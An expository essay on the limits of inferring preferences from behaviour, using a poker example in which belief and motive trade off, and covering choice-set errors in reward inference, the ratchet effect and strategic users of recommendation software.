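# Why observed behaviour, past behaviour and self-report may all fail to reveal what an agent wants

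## A poker hand that two opposite motives explain equally well

People who want to know what someone prefers often have little to go on except what that person does. When a shopper buys one brand instead of another, an observer infers that the shopper prefers it. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, and computer scientists who write programs to do it call it inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is useful and often right, but it is less secure than it looks because an action depends on both what the agent wants and what the agent believes about the situation. An observer who sees only the action can be wrong about both at once without noticing.

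Paul Samuelson started the economic tradition in 1938, when he proposed defining preference by choice to rid economics of mental quantities such as pleasure, which nobody could measure. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that by 1967 Sydney Afriat had shown how to construct a utility function (a number for each option, higher for options the agent likes better) from a finite list of choices, and that economists now fit such functions to people's past choices to predict choices nobody has seen yet.

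Estimating what people want can help predict how they would respond to a policy that has not been tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has hardly changed, so a model that only summarised past behaviour could not predict what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then simulated the effects of other taxes. By their estimates, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

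In machine learning, reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to specify what earns reward. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but much less clear for a task like scrambling an egg. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in which the program observes an expert and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, adds the example of a health economist who infers from doctors' treatment decisions how they weigh risk against benefit. Russell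 has also proposed the method as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values, and Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers who think it promising, point out that almost any record of human behaviour could serve as data.

### Preference, belief, policy, identification

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats a preference as an agent's subjective ranking of one thing above another. People have such preferences about nearly everything, including things they want only as a means. Someone who buys a train ticket, for example, wants it only in order to travel. The preferences worth finding are those for things the agent wants for their own sake, also called motives here. A reward function represents these preferences formally by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each action in a given situation.

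A belief is the probability the agent gives to some fact. Behaviour depends heavily on beliefs, which are easy to overlook. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what she eats next. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes people know all the relevant facts will infer that the person wanted to go for a walk.

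An agent's policy is the rule for what it would do in every situation it could meet. (Rawat and Rust warn that economists generally use the word for taxes and regulations.) A single action is one entry in the policy, and even a long record of someone's past actions is only a sample of it.

The central technical problem is identification. Preferences and beliefs together produce a policy, and Rawat and Rust ask whether this calculation can be reversed to recover a single set of preferences and beliefs from the policy. Preferences are identified if unlimited data would narrow the candidates to one, or to a family whose differences are harmless. For example, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which action is best. Without further assumptions, the policy isn't enough to identify a single set of preferences and beliefs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook,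 calls the inverse problem "inherently ill-posed" because several reward functions can make the same policy the best one.

### The hand

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann argued in a paper accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people value and how they err. The argument allows for some very odd agents, including ones who reliably do the opposite of what serves them, and Armstrong granted that it could feel abstract. He wanted an example involving an ordinary person, and Xavier O'Rourke developed one for him.

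Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and everyone shares five cards on the table. Alice has four tens. Only one pair of private cards would let Bob beat her, by giving him a straight flush (five cards in sequence, all of one suit). Bob has raised. Alice has no money left to raise him back, so she can only call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (let him have the pot), and Bob has no move after that.

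She can judge her chances in two ways. One is to count cards. She can see seven of the fifty-two, and the other forty-five make 990 possible two-card hands for Bob, only one of which beats her. If she also makes a small allowance for how Bob has been betting, she might put her chance of winning at 0.98. The other way is to watch Bob, who has played the whole hand with great confidence, and decide that he very probably has the winning cards. She might then put her chance at 0.2.

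She also has two possible motives. She may simply want the money, or she may want Bob and think that he will be more receptive to her later in the evening if he has beaten her at cards. In the second case, she wants to lose as much money as possible on this hand, but only as a means to attracting him.

Put 100 in the pot, with Bob's raise already in it, and let a call cost 50. Write p for Alice's own estimate of her chance of winning. A call wins 100 with probability p and loses 50 with probability 1 − p, so on average it brings her

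100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

Folding is worth zero, since the chips she has already put in are gone either way. Calling has an expected value of 150p − 50, where p is her probability of winning, so if she wants money she should call whenever p is above 1/3. The call is worth 97 when p is 0.98 and −20 when p is 0.2.

If she wants to lose, every sign flips, and the call is worth 50 − 150p. The value is the same whether she counts her own losses or Bob's takings. A fold gives him 100 for certain, and a call gives him 150 with probability 1 − p, which is 50 − 150p more on average. So this Alice calls whenever p is below 1/3.

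| What Alice believes | She wants money | She wants Bob, and so wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She is probably ahead (p = 0.98) | A call is worth +97: she calls | A call is worth −97: she folds |
| She is probably behind (p = 0.2) | A call is worth −20: she folds | A call is worth +20: she calls |

Now Alice calls. The observer can rule out two of the four cells, the one where she is confident and wants to lose and the one where she is worried and wants to win. In the remaining two, she either thinks she is ahead and wants the money, or thinks she is behind and wants Bob. The observer has learned how her belief and motive go together, but not yet which belief or which motive she has. A fold would have left the other two cells and the same problem.

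Each of the four Alices in the table does what serves her best, given what she thinks about Bob's cards, so the difficulty does not depend on irrationality.

Samuelson's recipe cannot show whether Alice is motivated by money or by Bob. Applied to this hand, it implies only that she likes calling at least as well as folding, which is true in both remaining cells. The question still has content, contrary to what a strict behaviourist could say, because her motive will affect how she plays next week against an opponent she doesn't care about, and the reason for inferring preferences was to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

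The example works only if Alice's interest in Bob makes her want to lose money to him. If she just wanted him to win the hand, she could guarantee it by folding, whatever her cards, so a call would count heavily against that motive. Armstrong's Alice wants to lose as much money as she can. Only this motive is the exact opposite of greed, and a call doesn't rule it out.

### How belief and motive trade off

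One call is very little data, and it is natural to hope that more of it would help. Suppose the same hand came up thousands of times, with Alice in the same frame of mind. Real people waver, and economists usually put this down to passing influences on the chooser that the observer cannot see. Under the standard assumption about how those influences vary, Rawat and Rust show, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of two actions equals the difference in their value to the agent. Let w stand for how much a chip matters to Alice, positive if she wants chips and negative if she wants to be rid of them. Then

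log(chance of a call ÷ chance of a fold) = w(150p − 50).

Suppose she calls 73 times in a hundred, which makes the left side almost exactly 1. A belief of p = 0.98 fits if w is about 0.01, a mild liking for money. A belief of p = 0.2 fits equally well if w is −0.05, a somewhat stronger wish to lose it. Every value of p except 1/3 has some w that fits. The data cannot identify p and w because there is only one equation for the two unknowns. A million more hands would pin down the 73 per cent to several decimal places but would not narrow the choice of p and w.

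An observer who learns either the motive or the beliefs from another source can infer the other from behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they could infer from the serves what each player believed about the odds of each type of serve. In poker, an observer who knows Alice's beliefs can infer her motive. In one situation Armstrong describes in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Alice glimpses Bob's cards, so the observer knows which row she is in and can infer her motive from her action.

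An observer who can't see what Alice believes about her hand has to guess, and a decent guess makes the call informative. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on the two motives and assumes that what Alice wants doesn't affect how she rates her cards. If the observer considers her equally likely to think she is ahead or behind, the call leaves the odds on her motive even. If the observer is 90 per cent sure that she thinks she is ahead, the call makes it 90 per cent likely that she wants money. The call multiplies the odds on money by the odds that she thinks she is ahead, so its strength as evidence depends entirely on what the observer assumed about her beliefs before she called.

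Given the card count, that assumption could reasonably be fairly strong. To go from giving Bob one chance in 990 of holding the pair to giving him four in five, Alice would have to think his manner nearly 4,000 times more likely with the straight flush than without it. Few mannerisms are that telling, even in poker. An observer who works this out has decent grounds to suspect that Alice wants the money if she calls. But this suspicion assumes that Alice has made a similar calculation, and Armstrong presents her two ways of judging Bob as heuristics, rough rules that a player with little time and a lot at stake might well rely on.

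The observer cannot infer Alice's belief from the scene either. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong models Alice as a short program. It makes one estimate from the cards and another from Bob's behaviour, weights them by a and 1 − a respectively, and calls if their sum is above one half. With estimates of 0.98 and 0.2, the program calls when a is above about 0.38. If the "greater than" sign is changed to a "less than" sign, it calls when a is below that figure. A change in the weight, which looks like a change of belief, can therefore cancel out a change in the sign, which looks like a change of goal. Armstrong then questions his own labels, because Alice may think Bob is a skilled bluffer, in which case his confidence should encourage her. Even an observer who can see Bob's face as well as Alice can, and knows that she is watching it closely, does not know whether it encourages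 or discourages her.

### Three ways out, and Armstrong's doubts

Armstrong considers other ways an observer might try to work out what Alice wants. The observer could look at the rest of her behaviour, but an Alice who mainly wants money might still take Bob as a consolation prize, and an Alice who wants Bob might have played hard for money earlier in the evening so that he would relish beating a worthy opponent. The observer could ask her, but people have very good reasons to mislead others about sex and poker strategy. The observer could also add more actions to the model, such as a further raise, but a realistic model would then need more beliefs about how Bob might respond and more motives, perhaps a dislike of risk or a wish for some mixture of Bob and the money.

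He thinks it plausible that Alice's total behaviour would be the same under either motive, but he concludes only that an observer could not tell the motives apart "with much confidence". If her behaviour would be identical, watching her could never shift the odds. The weaker conclusion allows her behaviour to provide some evidence, though not much. An observer might start at even odds, watch Alice for an evening, and come away thinking it 60 to 40 that she wants the money.

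## Consolation prizes: when the agent takes what it can get

Alice might leave with Bob at the end of the evening even if she was playing for the money. She calls, Bob turns over the straight flush, and she has no chips left. She can now go home alone or with Bob, whom she quite likes. She leaves with him as a consolation prize, because she can no longer win the money, which she wanted more. To an observer, this would look the same as if she had wanted him all along and called in order to lose.

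The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If Alice wants Bob, she may call hoping to lose, only to find that he was bluffing. She wins his chips, and he goes home in a bad mood. She then joins another table and plays to win, since she may as well have the money. An observer who watches only the second game will think she came for the money.

### Other reasons for leaving with Bob

Alice might be indifferent between Bob and the money, in which case she would be happy with either even if both were on offer. If Bob is only a consolation prize, she would give him up for the money. A record of her choices may not show which is true. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that when people have to pick one of two options, the data look identical whether they found the comparison clear, felt torn, or thought too little was at stake to matter.

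She might also have changed her mind. If she wanted money during the hand and Bob an hour later, her leaving with him reflects what she wanted by then and is a bad guide to why she called. Sometimes the choice itself causes the change. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* describes earlier studies in which people chose between two things they had valued equally, and afterwards tended to overvalue the one they had chosen and undervalue the other. So if Alice found the choice close, she may like Bob more the next morning than she did at the table.

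Or Bob might be a means to an end, perhaps because he is driving past her house or because she wants the other players to see her leave with him. A consolation prize, by contrast, is something the agent wants for its own sake, but less than something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees its user choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

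They prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can miss this distinction completely. The method assumes that people compare options by the reward each one contains, but people also consider what each option leads to. In the simplest case, even with unlimited data, the reward the method estimates for a stepping stone includes the value of everything the person expects to follow from it. In one example, a program has to cross a stepping stone, with a penalty of 1, to reach a large prize, and then has to wait a long time for another chance. A program trained on the estimated reward stays on the stepping stone for ever, which is the worst possible result.

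### What one evening is worth as evidence

The observer can still learn something from seeing Alice leave with Bob. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds that she wanted Bob rather than money by the chance that a Bob-seeker would leave with him, then divides by the chance that a money-seeker would. If the prior odds are even, and 90 per cent of Bob-seekers and 60 per cent of money-seekers would leave with him, the odds become 90 to 60, so the probability that she wanted Bob rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

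Another observer sees the same thing but thinks that only 5 per cent of money-seekers would settle for Bob. The odds become 90 to 5, so this observer is about 95 per cent sure that she wanted him. The two observers disagree only about how money-seekers behave when they can't have the money, and neither has seen any evidence about that.

Weak evidence adds up over repeated observations. If Alice leaves with Bob on ten evenings out of ten, and each evening is independent evidence, the odds that she wants Bob rather than money are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. A refusal is stronger evidence than an acceptance here. Only 10 per cent of Bob-seekers would go home alone on a given evening, against 40 per cent of money-seekers, so one refusal shifts the odds towards money by a factor of four. A typical money-seeker would leave with Bob on six evenings and go home alone on four. If Alice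 did the same, the odds would be about 22 to 1 that she wants money.

Alice's history is completely uninformative only if a Bob-seeker and a money-seeker would be equally likely to produce it, which is unlikely if the history is long and varied. If it includes even one evening when she could have had either Bob or the money but not both, the two should usually have chosen differently.

A long history can still give odds much lower than 58 to 1. The evenings may not be independent. If Alice and Bob became a couple after the first one, the other nine add almost no evidence. The observer may also be unsure of the 60 per cent figure. Suppose half of money-seekers are so fond of Bob that they leave with him 90 per cent of the time, and the other half do so only 30 per cent of the time. The average is 60 per cent, so the first evening still makes the odds 3 to 2. After ten evenings out of ten,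 the observer can be nearly certain that Alice isn't one of the less fond money-seekers. But the fond ones behave exactly like Bob-seekers, so the odds level off at 2 to 1.

### The options Alice had

How often a money-seeker leaves with Bob depends mainly on whether she could have had the money instead. An agent's choice set consists of the options it could have taken and knew about. Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado, shows why knowing about the options matters as much as being able to take them. To allow for such mistakes, Schwarz suggests in *Objects of revealed preference* describing options in terms that remain true even if the agent is wrong about them, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple".

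An agent's choice is its favourite if every option was open to it, but shows nothing about its preferences if only one was. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, work out what an observer can infer in between, knowing only the minimum number of options the agent had. Suppose Alice could end the evening with Bob, with the money or with neither, and at least two of these were open to her. If she leaves with Bob, he is her first or second choice, because she must have turned down something she liked less.

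Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. Some earlier studies of such choices had concluded that people are implausibly afraid of risk. If households might not have considered every deductible, a mild dislike of risk is enough to explain the data, and at least a quarter of households are effectively indifferent to risk. This explanation requires more than three in four households to have chosen from a limited set of deductibles.

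### When a learner is wrong about the options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a program learns a reward function from someone's choices but is wrong about which options they had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. She misses the cheaper packet next to it, which contains more peanuts. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

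They use a standard formula, called the Boltzmann choice rule, for how likely a person is to choose an option c from a choice set C:

chance of choosing c = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and at high values she almost always picks the best. With two options, this is the rule the previous section used for Alice's calls and folds. The options she didn't choose affect the probability of her choice because they are included in the sum in the denominator.

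To see how much they matter, suppose β is 1 and Alice values going home alone at 0, her second choice at 0.4 and her first choice at 2.2. The exponentials are then about 1, 1.5 and 9. If the money is gone, the probability of leaving with Bob is 9/10 for a Bob-seeker and 1.5/2.5 for a money-seeker, which are the 90 and 60 per cent used above. If the money is still available, the figures are 78 and 13 per cent, and seeing Alice leave with Bob makes it 86 per cent likely that she wanted him.

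Suppose Alice wants money but can't get any on ten evenings in a row, and she leaves with Bob on six of them and goes home alone on four. A program that accounts for the missing money will put the odds at 22 to 1 that she wants money. A program that wrongly assumes she could have had the money every time will get no evidence from the four evenings she went home alone, because with all three options open she would do that equally often whether she wanted money or Bob. It will multiply the odds that she wants Bob by six for each of the other evenings, reaching more than 46,000 to 1, so more data makes it more confident of the wrong answer. One clue to the error is that she went home alone on four evenings in ten, when with all three options open she should do so on fewer than one in ten.

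Freedman and colleagues divide such errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. In the A classes, the person could have taken the best option among those she had and those the program thinks she had. In the B classes, she couldn't, though the program thinks she could, so consolation prizes belong there. The number indicates how the program's list of options differs from the real one.

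| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | The program's list of options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Has every real option and some false ones | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves out some real options and adds false ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Has every real option and some false ones | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Leaves out some real options and adds false ones | 2.06 |

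There is no B1, because a program that adds no false options can't wrongly include the best one.

The regrets come from simulations in 20-by-20 grids with some squares covered in lava. A simulated person chose the best path on her list, and a program inferred from that path how she felt about lava and about taking more time. The program then planned its own path. Regret is how much worse the program's path was, by the person's true reward function, than the one it would have planned if it had been given her real options. A negative regret means that the error happened to help. Freedman and colleagues used four grids and six pairs of lists in each, for 24 runs per class.

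The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to what the program did. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half of the total for all 24 runs. With so few runs, the ninefold gap between B3 and B2 is imprecise, but the reason for the gap is clear from the logic of the two cases.

In one B3 example, the person can choose between only two paths, and both cross a lot of lava. She takes the slightly better one. The program's list of options omits the path she rejected and includes several shorter paths with less lava, which she couldn't have taken. Her path is the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the program infers that she likes lava and long walks, which is the opposite of the truth. In B2, the program's list includes every path she rejected, so if she rejected any, her choice can't be the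 worst on the list.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that assuming too large a choice set may be safer than assuming too small a one. A larger set makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely, and A2 errors helped slightly on average. They also prove that A1 and A2 errors cancel out if each of the two sets is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one, and the person would make the same choice from both, though real errors may not be balanced in this way.

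The advice protects against leaving out options that the person rejected, but not against including options she never had. For example, the peanut shopper noticed only one packet and rejected nothing, and the program goes wrong because its list is too long. An observer who thinks Alice could still have had the money makes the same mistake. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The program's list wrongly included one more path, which avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and that addition alone produced a regret of 0.67.

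This was early work, presented at a workshop, with simulated people and mostly random choice sets. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, later asked how much a small error in the model of human behaviour can distort the reward function that such a program infers. They could construct small errors that made the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people would lead to better inferences.

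### Finding out what the agent could have done

Economists have found large errors of the same kind in real markets. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, studied Californians who needed kidney dialysis. They estimate that patients' first-choice clinics accept them only 59.1 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed that patients attend the clinic they like best would conclude that the largest clinics are the most desirable, when many patients are there because a clinic they preferred was full. Asking people to rank their options doesn't always solve the problem, since some applicants for school places rank a safe school first even though they prefer another.

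Agarwal and Somaini separated preferences from options with two measurements. The distance from a patient's home to a clinic affects how much the patient wants to go there but, they assume, not whether the clinic has room. How busy the clinic is compared with its usual level affects whether it has room but not how much the patient wants to go. They prove that both kinds of measurement are necessary unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions. For Alice, the observer would need something that changes whether she can get money without changing how much she wants it, such as the other tables closing early, and something that makes Bob more or less appealing without affecting whether he is available. (An experimenter can also offer her new options on purpose.)

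What an agent wants can also affect which options it gets. If Alice wants Bob, she will flirt with him, which makes her more likely to have the chance to leave with him. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows how this can mislead an observer, using the example of a food delivery app. Half the customers prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive second sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the lists of 90 per cent of the sushi lovers and 10 per cent of the pizza lovers. Among customers who see two restaurants, 10 per cent order from the first sushi restaurant. Among those who see three, 90 per cent do. Adding the expensive restaurant changed nobody's order, but it looks as if it made the cheaper one more attractive.

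Wang proves that any pattern of choices could come from perfectly rational people if the options they see depend on their preferences. Data on how often each list appears help a great deal, and in the example they show that between 45 and 50 per cent of all customers would choose the first sushi restaurant from the list of three. An analyst can find the exact share by comparing several cities with different tastes, if the app uses the same rule everywhere and bases it on what it expects each customer to order.

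Robotics researchers meet this problem when a person demonstrates a task with awkward controls. A joystick may move only one joint of a robot arm at a time, which makes the demonstration slow and jerky. A program that copies the demonstration will move the same way, and one that infers a reward function may treat the jerkiness as part of what the person wants. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, instead trained a program to estimate how close each position was to the end of the task, whatever movements had led there. Their robot arm picked up an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one that copied the demonstrations. The method works only for tasks with a clear end state, because the researchers assume that the person is trying to reach it.

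Other researchers start from a known goal and infer what the agent could not do. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a program to search for paths close to an expert's that would have earned more reward. If a competent expert didn't take such a path, it was probably off limits. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, simulate two robots carrying an object together when one has a faulty joint or some other limit on its movements. The healthy robot may compensate so well that the fault is hard to detect from the faulty robot's behaviour alone, so their program also uses the healthy robot's movements.

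This is the same trade-off as between belief and motive in the poker hand. An observer who knows either the agent's goal or its options can infer the other. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a way to estimate both at once from the behaviour of several people with different preferences. The method assumes that they all face the same constraints, so it attributes what their behaviour has in common to the constraints and the differences to their preferences. An observer who watches only Alice can't make this comparison.

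### How people judge other people's choices

Young children pay some attention to what was available. In an experiment that Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) discuss in *The Child as Econometrician*, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. They then had to pick the toy that the squirrel liked, and did this twice with different toys. On average, the children picked the kind the squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that kind made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up only 18 per cent. Lucas and colleagues predicted these results closely with Bayes' rule and the same choice formula that Freedman and colleagues used.

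Adults often forget to make this adjustment. Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others’ Preferences*, ran six experiments with 10,092 Americans. In the first, which Chicago Booth describes, some participants chose a side dish from a menu of two or six and rated how much they liked it, while others saw someone else's choice and guessed how much that person would like it. People who chose from six dishes liked their choice more, as expected, since a longer menu is more likely to include something they love. The observers consistently underestimated this effect. They did better when the researchers had them consider menus of different sizes together, or asked them, before they guessed, to recall how many options there had been.

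## Behaviour shaped by who is watching

Suppose the observer has watched Alice play hard for money in every hand since the start of the evening. Armstrong pointed out that she might do this even if she wanted Bob, so that he would enjoy beating her later.

If 90 per cent of money-seekers but only 20 per cent of Bob-seekers would play hard all evening, seeing Alice do so turns even odds into 9 to 2, an 82 per cent chance that she wants money. If instead 80 per cent of Bob-seekers would play hard for show, the odds are 9 to 8, or 53 per cent. Watching more hands hardly helps, because a Bob-seeker who has decided to play hard for show will keep doing it.

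Alice misled the observer by accident when she took Bob as a consolation prize. Here she chooses her behaviour to lead Bob to a particular conclusion, and the observer reaches it too.

Many methods for inferring preferences assume that agents don't change their behaviour to influence whoever is learning from it. Software that recommends songs or videos, for example, usually treats a "like" as a reaction to the item alone. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this the assumption that behaviour is exogenous. Behaviour is exogenous if the agent would have done the same things had nobody been going to learn from them, and strategic if the agent chose some of them because of what an observer would infer and then do. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, make the assumption unusually explicit.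 Their method infers an agent's reward function from its responses to incentives, such as a teacher's gold stars, and they state that the agent "does not reason about incentive provisions in future interactions". A student who did reason this way might do no homework until the teacher offered more stars.

### The ratchet effect

A buyer values a month's use of some software at 10. The seller will offer it this month and next, and believes the buyer values it at either 10 or 4. If the buyer pays more than 4 this month, the seller concludes the value is 10 and charges 10 next month. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes it is 4 and charges 4. The buyer gives next month's gains a weight of 0.9.

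If a buyer who values the software at 10 buys it at a price p, they gain 10 − p now and nothing next month, when the price will be 10. If they refuse, they gain nothing now and 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 later, because next month's price will be 4. So the buyer accepts only if 10 − p is at least 5.4, which means a price of 4.6 or less. At a price of 7, the buyer gives up an immediate gain of 3 and refuses, just as someone who values the software at 4 would.

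The problem gets worse if the buyer and seller deal with each other forever. If one refusal fixes the price at 4 and one purchase fixes it at 10, a refusal saves the buyer 6 in every later round. With each round weighted at 0.9 of the one before, those savings are worth 6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 54, so the buyer will refuse every price above 4. The same is true for any weight of a half or more.

A seller who understands this will not assume that a buyer who refuses a price values the software at less than that price. Suppose half of all buyers value the software at 10, and the first price is 7. If all the high-value buyers refused, a refusal would carry no information, and the seller would do better to charge 10 next month (earning 5 on average) than to charge 4. But then the buyers would gain nothing by refusing. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy when two-thirds of the high-value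 buyers refuse and the seller responds to a refusal by charging 4 five times in nine. A refusal then lowers the probability that the buyer is a high-value one from 50 to 40 per cent, so it provides only weak evidence. If fewer than 40 per cent of buyers value the software at 10, they can all safely refuse, and a refusal provides no evidence.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, and they first studied it in planned economies. A planner who sees a factory do well raises its targets, so managers hold output down. Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), an early formal treatment, assumes that the planner commits in advance to a rule for revising targets. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole assume no such commitment, which they thought more realistic. In their two-period model, the planner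 doesn't know how productive the firm is and will use whatever it learns. The planner can still get a productive firm to reveal itself, but may have to offer a first-period scheme that would be too generous if there were no second period. The software seller could do something similar by starting at 4.6, which a high-value buyer would accept and a low-value buyer would not.

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied the version with a buyer and a seller, in which trade gradually reveals what the buyer is willing to pay. The effect doesn't require the buyer to have private information. In *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026), a retailer and its supplier know equally little about how many customers want a product, and both see every order and sale. Sales can't exceed stock, so the size of an order affects how much they learn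 about demand, and therefore the supplier's later prices. The retailer orders with those prices in mind, so its orders don't simply reflect how much it expects to sell.

### Workers who hide their ability

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2008) tested the theory on 159 students in France. Some played firms that owned a food stand on campus, and others played talented workers who rented it. A computer played the untalented workers, who made up two-thirds of the workforce and always produced little. A firm could see how much its worker had produced but not whether the worker was talented.

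In the first week the rent was low, and a talented worker earned 35 from high output and 22.5 from low output. The firm then set the rent for the next two weeks, in which a talented worker could earn 70 at the low rent but only 34 at the high one. So a talented worker who produced a lot and then faced the high rent earned 69 in all, while one who held back and then got the low rent earned 92.5.

Talented workers chose low output 4 per cent of the time when the game ended after the first week, and 62 per cent of the time when it continued for two more weeks. In the longer game, the rate rose from about half to around two-thirds as they gained experience. Four of the fourteen talented workers never held back, and Charness and colleagues think they hadn't grasped the problem. The rest had good reason to hold back, since firms charged the high rent after 92 per cent of high outputs and only 12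 per cent of low ones.

On these figures, the prospect of a second stage makes low output much weaker evidence that a worker lacks talent. Before seeing any output, a firm should think it 33 per cent likely that its worker is talented. Low output should reduce that to about 2 per cent in the one-week game, but only to about 24 per cent in the longer game.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Charness and colleagues describe one by Chaudhuri in which most people revealed their type immediately, even when doing so was going to put them at a disadvantage, and the other side often failed to exploit it. Cooper and colleagues, who recruited Chinese factory managers as well as students and paid them well, did find a ratchet effect, though players took some time to learn it. Hiding one's ability requires thinking a step ahead, which not everybody does. It is harder to establish how common this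 is at work. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) notes that anecdotes are plentiful but workers who restrict their output are difficult to identify, presumably because a researcher would have to know how much they could have produced.

Buyers behave similarly. Porat's *Bargaining with Algorithms* describes an experiment in which people could buy a gift card in successive rounds, at prices that depended on their earlier choices. Participants sometimes turned the card down even when it cost less than it was worth to them. Those who had a right to keep their data from the seller blocked it in rounds when they bought and allowed it in rounds when they refused, so that the seller would see mainly refusals.

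### Listeners who train their music player

Recommendation software gives people a milder reason to adjust their behaviour. The user wants good recommendations, and the software usually needs to learn the user's tastes in order to provide them. Cen and colleagues express the difference between a naive and a strategic user with two formulas. Let Z be a recommended item, B the user's behaviour towards it (such as listening to the end, or clicking "like"), and U(B, Z) the value of the experience to the user. A naive user responds to each item with

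the B that maximises U(B, Z).

A strategic user expects T recommendations in all, has some belief about how the algorithm chooses them, and adopts

the policy that maximises the expected value of U(B₁, Z₁) + U(B₂, Z₂) + … + U(B_T, Z_T).

The user's behaviour now affects which items come later. If T is 1, the two formulas give the same answer. Cen and colleagues use the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears that if she watches it, she will be shown only cat videos. Suppose this video is worth 2 to her, each later cat video 1, and each item from a more varied feed 1.5. She gains 2 by watching but loses 0.5 on each later recommendation, so she skips the video if more than four recommendations remain.

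Naive users would behave the same way whatever they believed about the algorithm and however long they expected to use it. Cen and colleagues tested this by varying both beliefs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person used a specially built music player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random from a bank of popular tracks, regardless of what the participant did, so differences in behaviour could not be due to differences in the music.

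For the incentive condition, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed that the researchers were studying what music people in general like. For the information condition, some participants learned before the second session that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some learned that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and some received no information about it.

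Participants who thought that likes and dislikes counted gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those who thought that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues report this as 1.9 times as many, though the ratio of these averages is closer to 1.8. The group given no information fell roughly midway between the other two. Average listening time barely differed between the groups. People who thought it counted may have varied it more from song to song, but that result was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

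The incentive of receiving recommendations also changed behaviour. Participants who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They spent less time on each song, presumably because they gave up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback.

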